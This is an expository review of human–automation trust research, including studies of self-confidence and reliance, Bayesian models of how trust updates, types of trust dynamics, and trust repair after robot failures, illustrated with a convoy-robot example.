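Patton reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, and found an average correlation of only 0.13. Operators' confidence in themselves might explain some of the remaining variation in dependence. Earlier studies had supported this idea, but Patton considered some too small and others hard to interpret because they varied several things at once. The earlier studies had also suggested, surprisingly, that people are no more likely to switch automation on when a task is difficult than when it is easy. Patton ran three experiments to test both claims.

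In the first study, 155 undergraduates managed a simulated warehouse. They matched package barcodes on one half of the screen while a truck filled with packages on the other half. Once a truck was full, they had three seconds to dispatch it. An automatic alert could signal when a truck was full, and it was right for 13 of 15 trucks. After trying the job with and without the alert, participants chose whether to have it on, once with easy barcodes and once with barcodes that were hard to tell apart.

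The hard barcodes reduced matching accuracy from 93 to 81 per cent and correct dispatching from 63 to 57 per cent. Yet between 55 and 60 per cent of people switched on the alert at both difficulty levels, with no significant difference. Their confidence in dispatching trucks by hand hardly changed either, at 6.55 out of 10 with the easy barcodes and 6.33 with the hard ones. Participants may not have noticed that they were dispatching trucks less well, or may have blamed the barcodes, which the alert did not help with.

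People who never used the alert reported much more self-confidence than trust, and the gap was smallest among those who used it both times. This agrees with Lee and Moray's account, but participants reported both after making each choice, so someone who had just worked without help might have reported high self-confidence partly to justify the decision.

Most participants switched on the alert, even though self-confidence was on average about one point higher than trust. The results therefore also don't support a simple rule that people use automation once trust exceeds self-confidence. An alert that leaves the decision to the user is useful even to someone who does the job well. The trust and self-confidence scores may not be directly comparable, since participants answered four questions about the alert and one about themselves.

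The other two experiments varied the difficulty of the task that the automation helped with. Participants watched ships move on a screen and had to find the one that was hunting or shadowing their own ship, and say which it was doing. An automated aid highlighted suspicious ships. The second experiment tested 50 people with between five and 20 ships, and use of the aid did not differ significantly across the four levels of difficulty. Patton then compared only the extremes and found that people used the aid on 52 per cent of trials with five ships and 63 per cent with 20. This is weak evidence, because the overall test had found no significant difference.

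The third experiment, with 86 people, widened the range to between two and 28 ships:

| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, with and without the aid | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Rated difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 2.37 | 4.06 | 4.29 |
| Trust minus self-confidence | −0.11 | 0.97 | 1.18 |
| Trials with the aid switched on | 45% | 78% | 83% |

When the number of ships rose from two to 15, the task became much harder, people's trust in the aid increased relative to their confidence in themselves, and they used the aid much more. All of these changed much less between 15 and 28 ships. So difficulty does seem to affect people's choices when the automation helps with the difficult task itself and the difference in difficulty is large enough to notice.

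Patton also tried to test whether actual or perceived difficulty mattered. Half of the participants saw two ships before they saw 15, and the rest saw 28 first, which should have made 15 seem harder to the first group. Both groups rated the 15-ship task about equally difficult, so Patton could not separate the two explanations.

Across the third experiment, the difference between trust and self-confidence had a correlation of 0.32 with use of the aid. This accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation in use, far below the 61 to 87 per cent that Lee reported. Self-confidence alone had a correlation nearly as strong, at −0.28, while the correlation for trust alone was much weaker, at 0.12. The studies are less contradictory than they seem, because Lee's model also included each operator's personal bias, and inertia makes the next choice easy to predict from the last one. A model with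 this information can predict use well even if the gap between trust and self-confidence contributes little.

### Are trust and self-confidence separate?

Earlier research usually treated operators' self-confidence and their trust in a machine as separate attitudes, which is the simplest case for subtracting one rating from the other. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) argues that the two are probably related, because people's self-confidence is strongly associated with their ability. This argument assumes that an operator's ability is also linked to their trust in the machine, which is plausible because a skilled operator will notice mistakes that a novice misses.

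A relation between the two ratings would make their difference harder to measure. Reliability, in this sense, is how consistent a measurement is, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect consistency. If each rating has a reliability of 0.8, both vary equally, and their correlation is *c*, the reliability of the difference is:

(0.8 − c) ÷ (1 − c)

If people's ratings of the machine and of themselves are uncorrelated, the difference between the two is as reliable as the ratings. If the correlation is 0.5, which could happen if people who rate the machine generously also rate themselves generously, the reliability of the difference falls to 0.6. Measurement error could therefore partly explain why the difference is only weakly related to people's choices. Patton tried to avoid this problem by asking participants directly how much they agreed that the automation was better than them at the task,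 and that they were better than the automation.

Researchers also need to specify which task an operator feels confident doing. *The Interplay Between Driver Dynamic Trust and Their Self-Confidence in Monitoring Automation* (2025) examines how drivers' trust in vehicle automation relates, from moment to moment, to their confidence in monitoring it. A driver who feels sure of catching the automation's mistakes may leave it on, while one who feels sure of steering well may switch it off. A question that combined these two kinds of confidence might show no relation between confidence and use, even if both kinds affected use.

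### When doubting the robot is reasonable

None of these studies shows how much weight the robot's judgement deserves in a particular case. That depends partly on how common threats are. Suppose, as in the earlier example of two districts, that a robot detects 90 per cent of threats and raises false alarms in 10 per cent of safe scenes. In a district where 60 per cent of scenes are dangerous, about 93 per cent of its alarms are correct. On a street where only 5 per cent of scenes are dangerous, about 32 per cent are correct, so it is reasonable for the operator to doubt most of them.

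The operator's own look at the scene is further evidence. Suppose that, without the robot, the operator recognises 80 per cent of threats and correctly judges 80 per cent of safe scenes to be safe. A dangerous scene then looks safe to them 20 per cent of the time and a safe scene 80 per cent of the time, so their impression that a scene is safe divides the odds of a threat by four. The robot's alarm multiplies the odds by nine, because it raises alarms in 90 per cent of dangerous scenes and 10 per cent of safe ones. When the two disagree, the odds in the quiet street are:

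(5 ÷ 95) × 9 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.12

This is a probability of about 11 per cent. The same calculation for both places gives:

| | Quiet street | Dangerous district |
|---|---|---|
| Robot raises an alarm | 32% | 93% |
| Robot raises an alarm, but the scene looks safe to the operator | 11% | 77% |

In Lin and colleagues' simulated patrol, students trusted the robot less when its report contradicted what they saw, and they may have been reasoning this way. In the dangerous district, however, the operator should still expect a bomb after seeing nothing wrong. The calculation also assumes that the robot and the operator make mistakes independently. If bad light hides a wire from both of them, the operator's impression that the van is safe is weaker evidence.

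An operator who doubts an alarm may still be right to act on it. Suppose driving past a bomb is 50 times as bad as halting for nothing. The operator should then halt the convoy whenever the probability of a threat exceeds about 2 per cent, even if the alarm is probably false. After an all-clear in the quiet street, the probability is only about 0.6 per cent, so the operator can drive on. An observer who saw the operator halt at every alarm might conclude that the operator trusted the robot completely, even though the operator thought most of its alarms were false.

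### Knowing which cases to hand over

Operators usually have no time to multiply odds, but they can still do well with a simpler method if they know when their own judgement is good. In another invented example, an operator feels sure in half of all cases and is right in 90 per cent of them. In the other half, the operator feels unsure and is right in 50 per cent. The robot is right 80 per cent of the time in both halves.

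| Method | Calculation | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Operator decides alone | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 | 70% |
| Operator always follows the robot | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 | 80% |
| Operator follows the robot only when unsure | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 | 85% |

The last method does better than either the operator or the robot alone. An operator who compared only their overall trust in the robot with their overall self-confidence would hand over every case, because the robot is better on average, and would score only 80 per cent.

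The gain disappears if the operator is overconfident. Suppose the operator also feels sure in some of the difficult cases, where they are in fact guessing, and keeps those too. If *q* is the share of difficult cases they wrongly keep, their score is:

0.85 − 0.15q

When *q* is one third, the score is 80 per cent, no better than always following the robot. An operator who wrongly feels sure in more than a third of the difficult cases would do better to ignore their own opinion. Too little confidence does less harm here, because an operator who doubts every easy case follows the robot throughout and still scores 80 per cent. But if the robot were right only 60 per cent of the time, needless doubt would do more harm, because each easy case handed over would lower the chance of a right answer from 90 to 60 per cent.

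### Do people know how good they are?

Several studies suggest that people are poor at judging their own ability against a machine's. In a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation that the researchers had based on the participants' own behaviour and that performed exactly as well as they did. Riley found that students had more self-confidence than pilots and were less inclined to hand tasks to automation, perhaps because the pilots knew automation better. According to Patton, Riley also found that people's self-confidence affected how they used automation but did not accurately reflect their competence. Other studies found that people often overestimate themselves most on difficult tasks, where a machine's help might matter most.

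In Patton's second experiment, people who found the hostile ship less often on their own were no more likely to use the aid. The correlation between unaided accuracy and use was 0.007. On average, people answered 26 per cent of trials correctly without the aid and 43 per cent with it, so those who left it off appear to have made a serious mistake.

Some of them may have been right, since 13 of the 50 participants did worse with the aid than without it. Everyone also did the unaided trials first, so practice may explain some of the average improvement. Each person had only 16 trials without the aid and 16 with it, so luck alone could easily raise or lower someone's apparent benefit by 15 percentage points. Both the participants and the researcher would have found it hard to tell how much the aid helped each person, which makes a weak correlation between benefit and use less surprising.

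Patton's experiments are also a limited guide to the method in the previous example, because they measured self-confidence over a whole block of trials or the whole experiment. Someone can be overconfident about their general skill and still know which of their answers were guesses. Knowing which answers are guesses is what lets an operator divide the cases well between themselves and the robot.

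### Five trials with a rescue robot

Operators may become more confident in themselves while learning to work with a robot. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) asked 20 people to steer a simulated robot through a disaster site to a victim and back. Participants could drive the robot with a joypad or click on a destination and let it navigate there itself. For half of them, only the operator could switch between these modes (human-initiative control). For the other half, the software could also switch modes when it calculated that progress was too slow (mixed-initiative control).

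The task gave operators good reasons to switch between driving the robot by hand and letting it drive itself. In every trial, a visual puzzle occupied the operator for 30 seconds, which made driving by hand harder. At another point in the trial, noise disturbed the robot's laser sensor for 30 seconds, which made its own navigation worse. An operator who recognised both problems could let the robot drive during the puzzle and take over during the noise.

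After each of five trials, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they were confident of completing the task and that their performance was important to the team's success. Chiou and colleagues averaged the two ratings as a measure of self-trust. In the mixed-initiative group of ten people, self-trust rose significantly, from 3.75 in the first trial to 4.5 in the fifth. In the human-initiative group, it rose from 4.15 to 4.7, which was not significant.

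These figures do not show that sharing the initiative with a robot builds self-confidence. Self-trust rose by 0.75 points in one group and 0.55 in the other, a small difference with only ten people in each. The human-initiative group also finished with the higher score. Practice could explain both increases, since everyone repeated the same route five times.

The rise in self-trust may have been justified, because participants also performed better as they practised. But the study cannot show whether each person's confidence matched their skill. In the mixed-initiative group, Chiou and colleagues found no relation between self-trust and how quickly people finished, but ten people are too few to rule one out. One of the two statements was also about how important the operator's contribution was, and a contribution can be important even when the operator performs badly.

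In the mixed-initiative group, trust in the robot also rose, from 4.6 to 4.9, but self-trust rose more, so the gap between the two narrowed from 0.85 to 0.4 points. Reporting only the gap would make it look as if these operators had come to trust the robot less, which is a practical reason to publish the two ratings separately.

Chiou and colleagues also measured locus of control, which is how far people believe that events in their lives depend on their own actions rather than on luck or other people. In the human-initiative group, people who believed more strongly in their own influence trusted the robot less (correlation −0.67). The mixed-initiative group showed no such relation. The researchers suggest that people who feel solely responsible for the result are reluctant to hand over control, and so don't learn what the robot can do. Yet participants in both groups let the robot navigate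 more than three quarters of the time. None of them believed strongly that outside forces control their lives, so the study provides little evidence about operators who do.

### Feedback on the machine and on oneself

If operators misjudge themselves, showing them how they compare with the machine might help. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) summarises experiments in which Dzindolet and colleagues tested this. People who had never used an automated aid tended to assume it was trustworthy, so they relied on it even where their own judgement was better. After working with it, they trusted it less and tended not to use it, even when it outperformed them. Continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own eliminated this disuse, even when participants could not see the aid's individual decisions.

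People may underuse a good aid because its mistakes are easier to notice than their own. An operator learns that the robot raised a false alarm as soon as someone opens the empty box, but never learns of having driven past a hidden device that didn't go off. A running comparison counts both kinds of error together.

Comparing their own performance with the aid's seems to matter more to operators than feedback alone. In Patton's second experiment, participants learned after every trial whether their answer was correct, and they could see their score. Some still left the aid off although they were performing very badly. They did not learn whether the aid had been right, so they did not know that they could have done better with it. But the two research programmes used different tasks, which could also explain why their results differ.

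The example of the sure and unsure operator shows a limit of feedback on average performance. An operator who learns that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, and that they themselves are right 70 per cent of the time, has good reason to always follow the robot. That would raise their score to 80 per cent. To reach 85 per cent, they need to know how accurate they are when they feel sure and when they don't.

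Some poor choices have other causes that feedback can't correct. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* identifies three kinds of error. In a recognition error, the operator doesn't realise that both automatic and manual options are available. In an appraisal error, they misjudge how useful one or both options would be. In an action error, they knowingly choose the worse option. Feedback on performance mainly addresses appraisal errors. A patrol operator may know that the robot reads a chemical sensor better, but still insist on checking personally because they will have to answer for any deaths. This operator needs a clear agreement about responsibility more than further feedback on performance.

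### Deciding before the robot reports

Another remedy is for operators to record their own judgement before they see the robot's. This prevents them from simply adopting its answer, and it gives them the record they need to learn when they are right. For each van, for example, the operator could press "safe" or "threat" and then "sure" or "unsure" before the robot's report appears. Rivers and colleagues had all their participants record their judgement first, so their study cannot show whether doing so improved the use of the robot's advice.

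The method takes time away from checking the robot's reports. The busy operator described earlier had 25 spare minutes an hour, enough to check 33 reports at 45 seconds each. If recording a judgement took five seconds, doing so for all 60 reports in an hour would take five of those minutes and leave time for only 26 checks. Asking for a judgement on one report in six would take less than a minute an hour.

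Delay can be more serious than the extra work. A convoy travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers about 42 metres in five seconds. If the robot held back an alarm until the operator had recorded an opinion, the convoy could reach the bomb. The method is better suited to photographs that can wait, or a van the convoy has already stopped to examine.

Committing to an answer may also make people defend it. An operator who has pressed "safe" and "sure" might look for reasons to dismiss the robot's alarm to avoid being wrong. Designers can limit this by treating the first answer as provisional and making it easy to change, but the operator must still be willing to change it.

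It takes operators a long time to learn from scores how good their own judgement is. If an operator is right in 45 of 50 cases in which they felt sure, their true accuracy in such cases could plausibly be from about 80 to 97 per cent. On a quiet road where one scene in 20 is dangerous, they would have to pass about 1,000 scenes to meet 50 threats, and they might not learn the truth about most of them.

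Experience on the road can even make operators more confident in poor judgement. In the quiet street of the earlier example, an operator who dismissed every alarm would be right 68 per cent of the time. Over the weeks, the operator might become more confident at spotting false alarms without being able to tell them from real ones, and only missed bombs would reveal the problem.

Recorded scenes with known answers avoid these difficulties. In a training session, an operator could judge several hundred scenes, half of them dangerous, and then compare their accuracy with the robot's at noon and at dusk, and when they felt sure and when they felt unsure. It may help for operators to start without the robot's judgement. In Patton's warehouse experiment, people who first did the job by hand later chose the alert more often than those who first did it with the alert, perhaps because they could see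 what it added.

Accuracy figures from such training would not apply directly on the road. With half the training scenes dangerous, alarms from both the operator and the robot would be right far more often than on a quiet street. Trainers would have to explain how the figures change where threats are rare. Operators would also need to repeat the test from time to time, because someone who leaves most of the work to a robot may lose the skill that the first test measured.

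## How does trust change from one encounter to the next?

Between formal tests, operators judge a robot by how it performs in use. Each time one of its reports turns out right or wrong, they gain a little more evidence, and their trust after 100 reports depends on how much weight they gave to each one. Several researchers have therefore modelled trust as an estimate that people revise after every success or failure.

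### Trust as a running estimate

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe an operator's trust with two numbers. The number *a* stands for good experience and *b* for bad experience. Neither starts at zero, because people bring expectations from other machines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model predicts:

trust = a ÷ (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, the success weight, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *b*, the failure weight. Together, *a* and *b* define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each level of trust is, and the formula gives the mean of that distribution.

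Suppose an operator starts with *a* = 6 and *b* = 4, and has a success weight of 1 and a failure weight of 3:

| | a | b | Trust | Trust after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| After 5 successes | 11 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| After 50 successes | 56 | 4 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the model, one success at the start would raise trust from 0.60 to 0.64, while one failure would lower it to 0.46. After five successes, a single failure still erases nearly all the trust gained, but after 50 it hardly changes trust. The model reproduces two findings from earlier experiments, that failures usually change trust more than successes do and that trust becomes more stable as people keep working with the same machine.

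If the robot is right in a share *r* of encounters, trust eventually settles at:

(r × success weight) ÷ (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

If successes have a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 3, trust in a robot that is right 90 per cent of the time settles at 0.75. This may be reasonable if a failure does more harm than a success does good. But researchers then can't treat a trust rating of 0.75 as an estimate that the robot is right three times in four, or measure calibration just by subtracting the rating from the robot's accuracy.

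Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who supervised four simulated drones over 100 trials. The drones' threat detection was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable, and participants rated their trust after each trial. The model's predictions had an average error of 0.072, compared with 0.101 for a model based on Lee and Moray's work and 0.139 for Optimo. The comparison put Optimo at a slight disadvantage because it can also use the operator's behaviour, which the researchers left out of all three models.

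The two older models use linear rules, as does the model in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), where people watched a robot clear a table. Under these rules, the effect of a failure does not shrink as the robot's record gets longer. For most of the 39 participants, ratings varied at first and then levelled off, so a model with a growing record fitted them better.

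### When the machine has got worse

A long record of success keeps trust from dropping sharply after a few unlucky failures, but it also slows the loss of trust when the robot becomes less reliable. Suppose a software update makes the robot in the example fail half the time. If an operator had seen five successes before the update, their trust would, on average, fall below 0.60 after about three more encounters. If they had seen 50, it would take about 29 encounters, including about 14 failures, or roughly a quarter of a patrol shift with 120 stops.

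This example extends the model beyond the evidence. Guo and Yang assume that the robot's ability stays the same, which they list as a limitation of the model. The drones in their data did not get better or worse, so the experiment can't show how quickly people notice a change. Someone who sees three failures in a row after months without any might well decide that something has broken and disregard the robot's earlier record.

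One way to represent this is to let old experience fade. Suppose the operator's *a* and *b* both shrink by 5 per cent before each new encounter is added. After 50 successes and the same update, trust would fall below 0.60 within about nine encounters instead of 29. But this operator would also overreact to chance failures. A single one would lower their trust from 0.98 to 0.85, even if the robot was still excellent.

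An operator who knows why the robot might have changed can avoid this trade-off. After hearing about a software update, a repair or a move to a colder region, the operator has reason to give the old record less weight before any failures occur, rather than waiting for failures to reveal a change.

### People who update and people who do not

Some participants' ratings did not follow the model. Guo and Yang sorted people by their average trust and by how far their ratings departed from the model's predictions, and found three types. "Bayesian decision makers" had fairly high trust that changed as the model predicted. The trust of "oscillators" swung widely. The trust of "disbelievers" stayed low, and four of the 39 participants reported very low trust almost throughout.

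*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) reports the same types in a different task, in which 45 people searched 100 simulated houses. A drone advised them whether to enter each house directly, which was dangerous, or to send in an armoured vehicle first, which took about ten seconds longer. Disbelievers had lower expectations of automation than the other two types. Oscillators reported more frustration than Bayesian decision makers.

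Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, give the best figures for how common the types are. Their 130 participants, who were 23 years old on average, had ten seconds at each of 100 sites to keep a drifting circle on target with a joystick while looking for a person in four photographs. They could see only one of the two displays at a time. An automatic detector announced "danger" or "clear", and participants could either accept the result or switch displays to check.

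| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 91 (70%) | 25 (19%) | 14 (11%) |
| Followed the detector without checking | 42% | 18% | 40% |
| Checked the photographs | 51% | 78% | 54% |
| Tracking score, out of 1,000 | 695 | 562 | 712 |
| Detection score, out of 500 | 387 | 402 | 375 |

Disbelievers tracked worse because of their checking, and their detection scores were not significantly better than anyone else's. But this result depends on the scoring, which gave twice as many points for tracking as for detection. If missing a person had led to a death, the disbelievers' habits might have seemed wiser.

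Chung and Yang report that the three types occurred at every level of reliability they tested, from 62 to 70 per cent, and in similar proportions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The detector found 80 per cent of threats and raised a false alarm at 40 per cent of safe sites in every condition, and only the number of threats varied:

| Overall reliability | Sites with a threat | Alarms that were right | All-clears that were right |
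|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 10 in 100 | 18% | 96% |
| 70% | 50 in 100 | 67% | 75% |

The "less reliable" detector gave much better all-clears. It would have been best to check its alarms and accept its all-clears, but a participant who did this could not express it on a single trust scale.

The word "Bayesian" also implies more learning than the figures support. With the group's average starting values and weights, the model predicts that trust would rise only from 0.64 to 0.66 over 100 trials with a 66 per cent reliable detector. The averages may hide large differences between people, but this method would count someone whose trust hardly changes as a good updater, because their trust is easy to predict. In this group, successes also had a slightly higher average weight (2.21) than failures (1.88), contrary to the usual finding. Perhaps people stop reacting strongly to failures when a third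 of the detector's reports are wrong.

It is also unclear whether there are really three types. The sorting method divides any set of people into groups, and researchers choose the number of groups by judging when further divisions stop improving the fit. Other studies that Chung and Yang describe found two types. In one of them, Liu and colleagues studied people taking over from an automated car. A "confident" group started with more trust than a "skeptical" group, lost it more slowly after a violation and recovered more of it. People could differ only in degree, with each study choosing where to divide them.

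If the types are real, it would help to know each person's type in advance. Chung and Yang built a decision tree that predicted type from seven characteristics, including neuroticism, extraversion and expectations of automation, and it was right 70 per cent of the time. Guessing that everyone is a Bayesian decision maker would have been equally accurate, since 70 per cent of people were. Unlike that guess, the tree identified some of the disbelievers and oscillators, but it was tested on only about 26 people. The most dependable result is probably that disbelievers expect less of automation, because Bhat and colleagues also found this.

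### A bank of goodwill

In these models, only the robot's successes and failures change trust. In *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, De Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020) argue that a long working relationship also depends on how the partners treat each other. They draw on the psychologist John Gottman's research on couples. Gottman plotted the running total of positive minus negative exchanges in a conversation, and couples whose total kept rising tended to do better later.

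The theory applies this idea to robots as relationship equity, the goodwill that builds up between two partners over repeated encounters. Good work increases it, and a joke, an apology or an honest admission of weakness may too, while failures and hostile acts reduce it. A partnership with plenty of equity can survive a failure that would badly damage a new one.

Equity differs from the trust estimate because it is a total rather than a proportion. If all encounters count equally, a robot with 60 successes and ten failures has the same proportion of successes as one with six successes and one failure, but its equity is 50 rather than 5. Both theories imply that trust is harder to reduce after the longer record. However, goodwill can come from pleasant conversation as well as good work, so under the equity theory an operator could more easily forgive a robot that doesn't deserve it.

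De Visser and colleagues want robots to repair trust that has fallen too low and dampen trust that is too high. A robot can repair trust with, for example, an apology, an explanation or a promise. It can dampen trust by showing its operator what its failures look like, displaying its past performance or stating how likely it is to be right. It may need to dampen trust after a lucky success or a mistake that nobody noticed.

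What the robot should do depends on whether it sees a failure coming:

| | The robot then fails | The robot then performs as expected |
|---|---|---|
| It expected to fail | It has already lowered expectations and can refer back to its warning | It has run itself down for nothing, which may cost trust over time |
| It did not expect to fail | It needs to repair trust afterwards | It has nothing to correct |

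If the patrol robot has data showing that its camera works poorly at dusk, it can warn the operator before the first dark culvert. Failures it can't predict will still come without warning, and de Visser and colleagues think these may be the most frequent.

The theory also predicts that partners with little equity will rely on formal work agreements about who checks what, while partners with more will coordinate informally. This may describe human teams well, but informal coordination is a doubtful goal for a convoy. Ship and aircraft crews keep using checklists however well they get on, because even trusted colleagues can make mistakes.

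The theory is hard to test as a whole. De Visser and colleagues deliberately leave open how to measure trust and say their model is not ready to run on a computer. Researchers have tested parts of the theory, mostly trust repair.

### Apologies, explanations and denials

In *Trust Repair in Human-Agent Teams* (Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues, 2022), people played a game resembling a first-person shooter with a robot partner that failed to detect an approaching enemy. The robot then apologised, with an expression of regret, an explanation of what had happened, both or neither. In a longer account of the experiment, Kox and Kerstholt report that trust recovered significantly only when the robot expressed regret, and more so when it also gave an explanation.

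This need not conflict with the experiment in which a robot kept people's trust by explaining why it had left the planned route. That robot gave its reason as it turned, before anyone knew how the detour would end, and the turn could have been a sensible choice. An explanation for a missed enemy comes after the harm and may only confirm that the robot has a dangerous weakness.

Regret is an odd basis for trust because it carries no information about the next encounter. A robot that apologizes for missing an enemy in the rain will miss another if the rain continues. The right explanation helps the operator predict how the robot will perform. If mud had covered the sensor and someone has since cleaned it, the operator has good reason to give the failure less weight. If an apology restores trust when nothing has been fixed, the operator may overtrust the robot. Experiments on trust repair usually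 treat recovered trust as a success, which makes sense only if the robot is reliable enough to warrant it.

There is still a case for having robots express regret after mistakes. A human colleague who shows no concern after a serious mistake gives others reason to doubt that they will try to avoid the next one. If operators judge a robot's goodwill as well as its competence, an expression of regret addresses its goodwill, though it is unclear whether a machine's regret is evidence of anything.

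Attempts to repair trust also seem to become less effective after repeated violations. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) summarises work by Esterwood and Robert that compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises. After three violations, none of them fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. This is reassuring for calibration, because a robot that keeps failing should not regain trust through words alone. In further work, apologies were more effective when people thought the robot could feel emotion, and explanations were more effective when people thought it had intentions.

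Denial is the riskiest of the four strategies on a patrol. If the robot says it did not miss anything, the operator needs a way to check, and a false denial hides a weakness the operator needs to know about.

How trust changes may also depend on who the operator is. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, ran the same experiment with soldiers and civilians. They tested apologies after a violation and had the machine communicate its uncertainty, which comes close to dampening. The results differed between the two groups, so designers of military robots should be careful with findings from students. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, compare violations a partner commits by mistake with those that follow from a decision to trade one goal for another. The distinction matters for repair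 because better sensors might prevent a mistake but would not change the robot's priorities.

### Ten missions with a faulty pilot

Most of these experiments involve one person, one robot and a single session. Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, followed 22 teams through ten missions with a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. In each team, one participant planned the route and another photographed targets. Both sent text messages to a pilot they believed was an autonomous agent. The pilot was actually a trained experimenter who used a script and a restricted vocabulary.

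Each team attended two seven-hour sessions, one or two weeks apart, and flew 40-minute missions. Every mission from the second onwards included two failures. In an automation failure, someone's display stopped working properly. In an autonomy failure, the pilot itself gave false information or did the wrong thing. The last mission also included a cyber attack. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after the fourth mission, at the end of the first session, and after the tenth.

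Participants' trust in the pilot fell between the two sessions, but their willingness to be vulnerable to their teammates, measured separately, did not change. The pilot had failed on three missions by the first questionnaire and nine by the second, so the fall is consistent with failures gradually outweighing a good first impression. But every team experienced failures, so the study can't rule out fatigue or boredom on the second long day as the cause. With only two measurements, it also can't show whether trust fell steadily or dropped after one bad mission.

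The researchers also examined minute-by-minute message patterns to see which teams coped with the failures. In teams where members tended to send messages in the same minutes, people trusted the pilot more but recovered from fewer of its failures. Teams with very stable message patterns trusted the pilot less and recovered from more failures. Demir and colleagues suggest that to overcome an autonomy failure, people had to notice that the pilot was behaving strangely and keep correcting it, and that they lost trust in the process.

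If so, the fall in trust was partly a sign of good work. An earlier study by Grimm and others, described by Demir and colleagues, supports this reading, because trust in the autonomous teammate fell in high-performing teams but stayed about the same in low-performing ones. A commander who judged those teams by trust ratings alone might therefore have sent the better ones for retraining.

These relations are fairly weak, with message patterns accounting for 16 per cent of the differences in trust and 28 per cent of the differences in recovery from autonomy failures. The analysis also treated the two sessions of each team as if they came from different teams, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

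### An unreliable robot that ended with the most trust

Kalluri reports a computer simulation of teams with five people and five robots that seems to contradict all this. The simulated people ended up trusting the least reliable robots most. They had worked with those robots for about 33 hours, and only a third of tasks had succeeded. Kalluri takes this as a sign that working with an unreliable machine for a long time can inflate trust, which then survives repeated failure.

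The simulation had no human participants. Each simulated person was a set of numbers that changed according to rules, and the starting level of trust differed between scenarios:

| Scenario | Robot reliability | Trust at the start | Trust at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | +8.6 |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | +18.2 |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61.4 | +11.4 |
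| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | +3.2 |
| Optimal | 82% | 50 | 62.6 | +12.6 |

The unreliable robot ended with the most trust because it had the most at the start. But it gained the least trust, and the most reliable robot gained the most. The scenarios also differed in how much the robots communicated and explained, so the table can't isolate the effect of reliability. Kalluri isolated it in another set of runs, where more reliable robots earned more trust, with a correlation of 0.59.

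Trust in the unreliable robot rose even though task results alone should have lowered it, since failures were twice as common as successes and had more effect under the rules. Other rules must have raised it, probably those for communication, since messages from robots also affected trust. Kalluri had aimed for rules that would make total losses of trust 1.3 to 1.7 times as large as total gains, but in the five scenarios losses were only 0.07 to 0.55 times the gains. The simpler reading is that the rules let trust grow too easily, though the paper presents the result as a discovery about when losses outweigh gains.

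Kalluri checked the simulation against a meta-analysis of real experiments, and four of eight correlations fell within the expected range. The check is not fully independent because the meta-analysis also supplied some of the simulation's settings. It also measures how strongly various factors relate to trust, so it provides little evidence about how trust develops over 33 hours.

The result therefore comes from the model's rules and starting values, but how long a good first impression can survive poor performance is still a fair question about people. The two models imply opposite answers. With the weights of 1 and 3 used earlier, the estimate *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*) for a robot that is right 40 per cent of the time would fall towards 0.18, whatever the operator thought at first. An experiment could decide between the models by giving people a poorly performing robot after either a glowing or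 a neutral introduction, then tracking whether and when the two groups' trust converged.

### Tracking trust while the work goes on

Such an experiment would need many measurements, and each request for a rating interrupts the work. Guo and Yang calculated how much accuracy their model loses when people give ratings less often. The average error was 0.059 with a rating every second trial, 0.072 with one every ten trials, and 0.085 with one every 25. On a patrol with 120 stops, an operator could therefore give about five ratings instead of 60, and the average error would rise by about 44%. This holds only if the robot's ability stays constant and the system gets immediate feedback on whether each report was right. Neither condition is certain on a real road.

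Another method lets operators choose when to rate their trust. Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024), in *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, had 65 people direct a robot arm that sorted blocks in a simulated space station. They could update their trust rating at any time with a slider below the video. The screen named which of two programs the arm was using. One always placed the block correctly, while the other misplaced it half the time.

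Regular ratings can usually show only that trust has changed since the last rating. A slider that operators move during the task can link the change to a particular event, such as the robot arm putting a block in the wrong place. People said afterwards that they had changed their rating because of the robot's performance. But when they moved the slider depended mainly on how far the arm had got with the task, and little on its performance or their level of trust. They seem to have waited for a natural break. A slider that stays still is also ambiguous, because the operator may have nothing to report or may be too busy to report it. This is a particular problem on a patrol, where the busy moments are the interesting ones.

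Sensors could avoid this problem by inferring trust from the body. Guo and Yang describe a study that used brain activity and the skin's electrical response to classify people as trusting or distrusting, and other studies that used eye movements. Demir and colleagues describe research in which team members' arousal predicted their willingness to trust an autonomous agent when something unexpected happened. These measures don't require the operator to answer questions and can detect changes within seconds.

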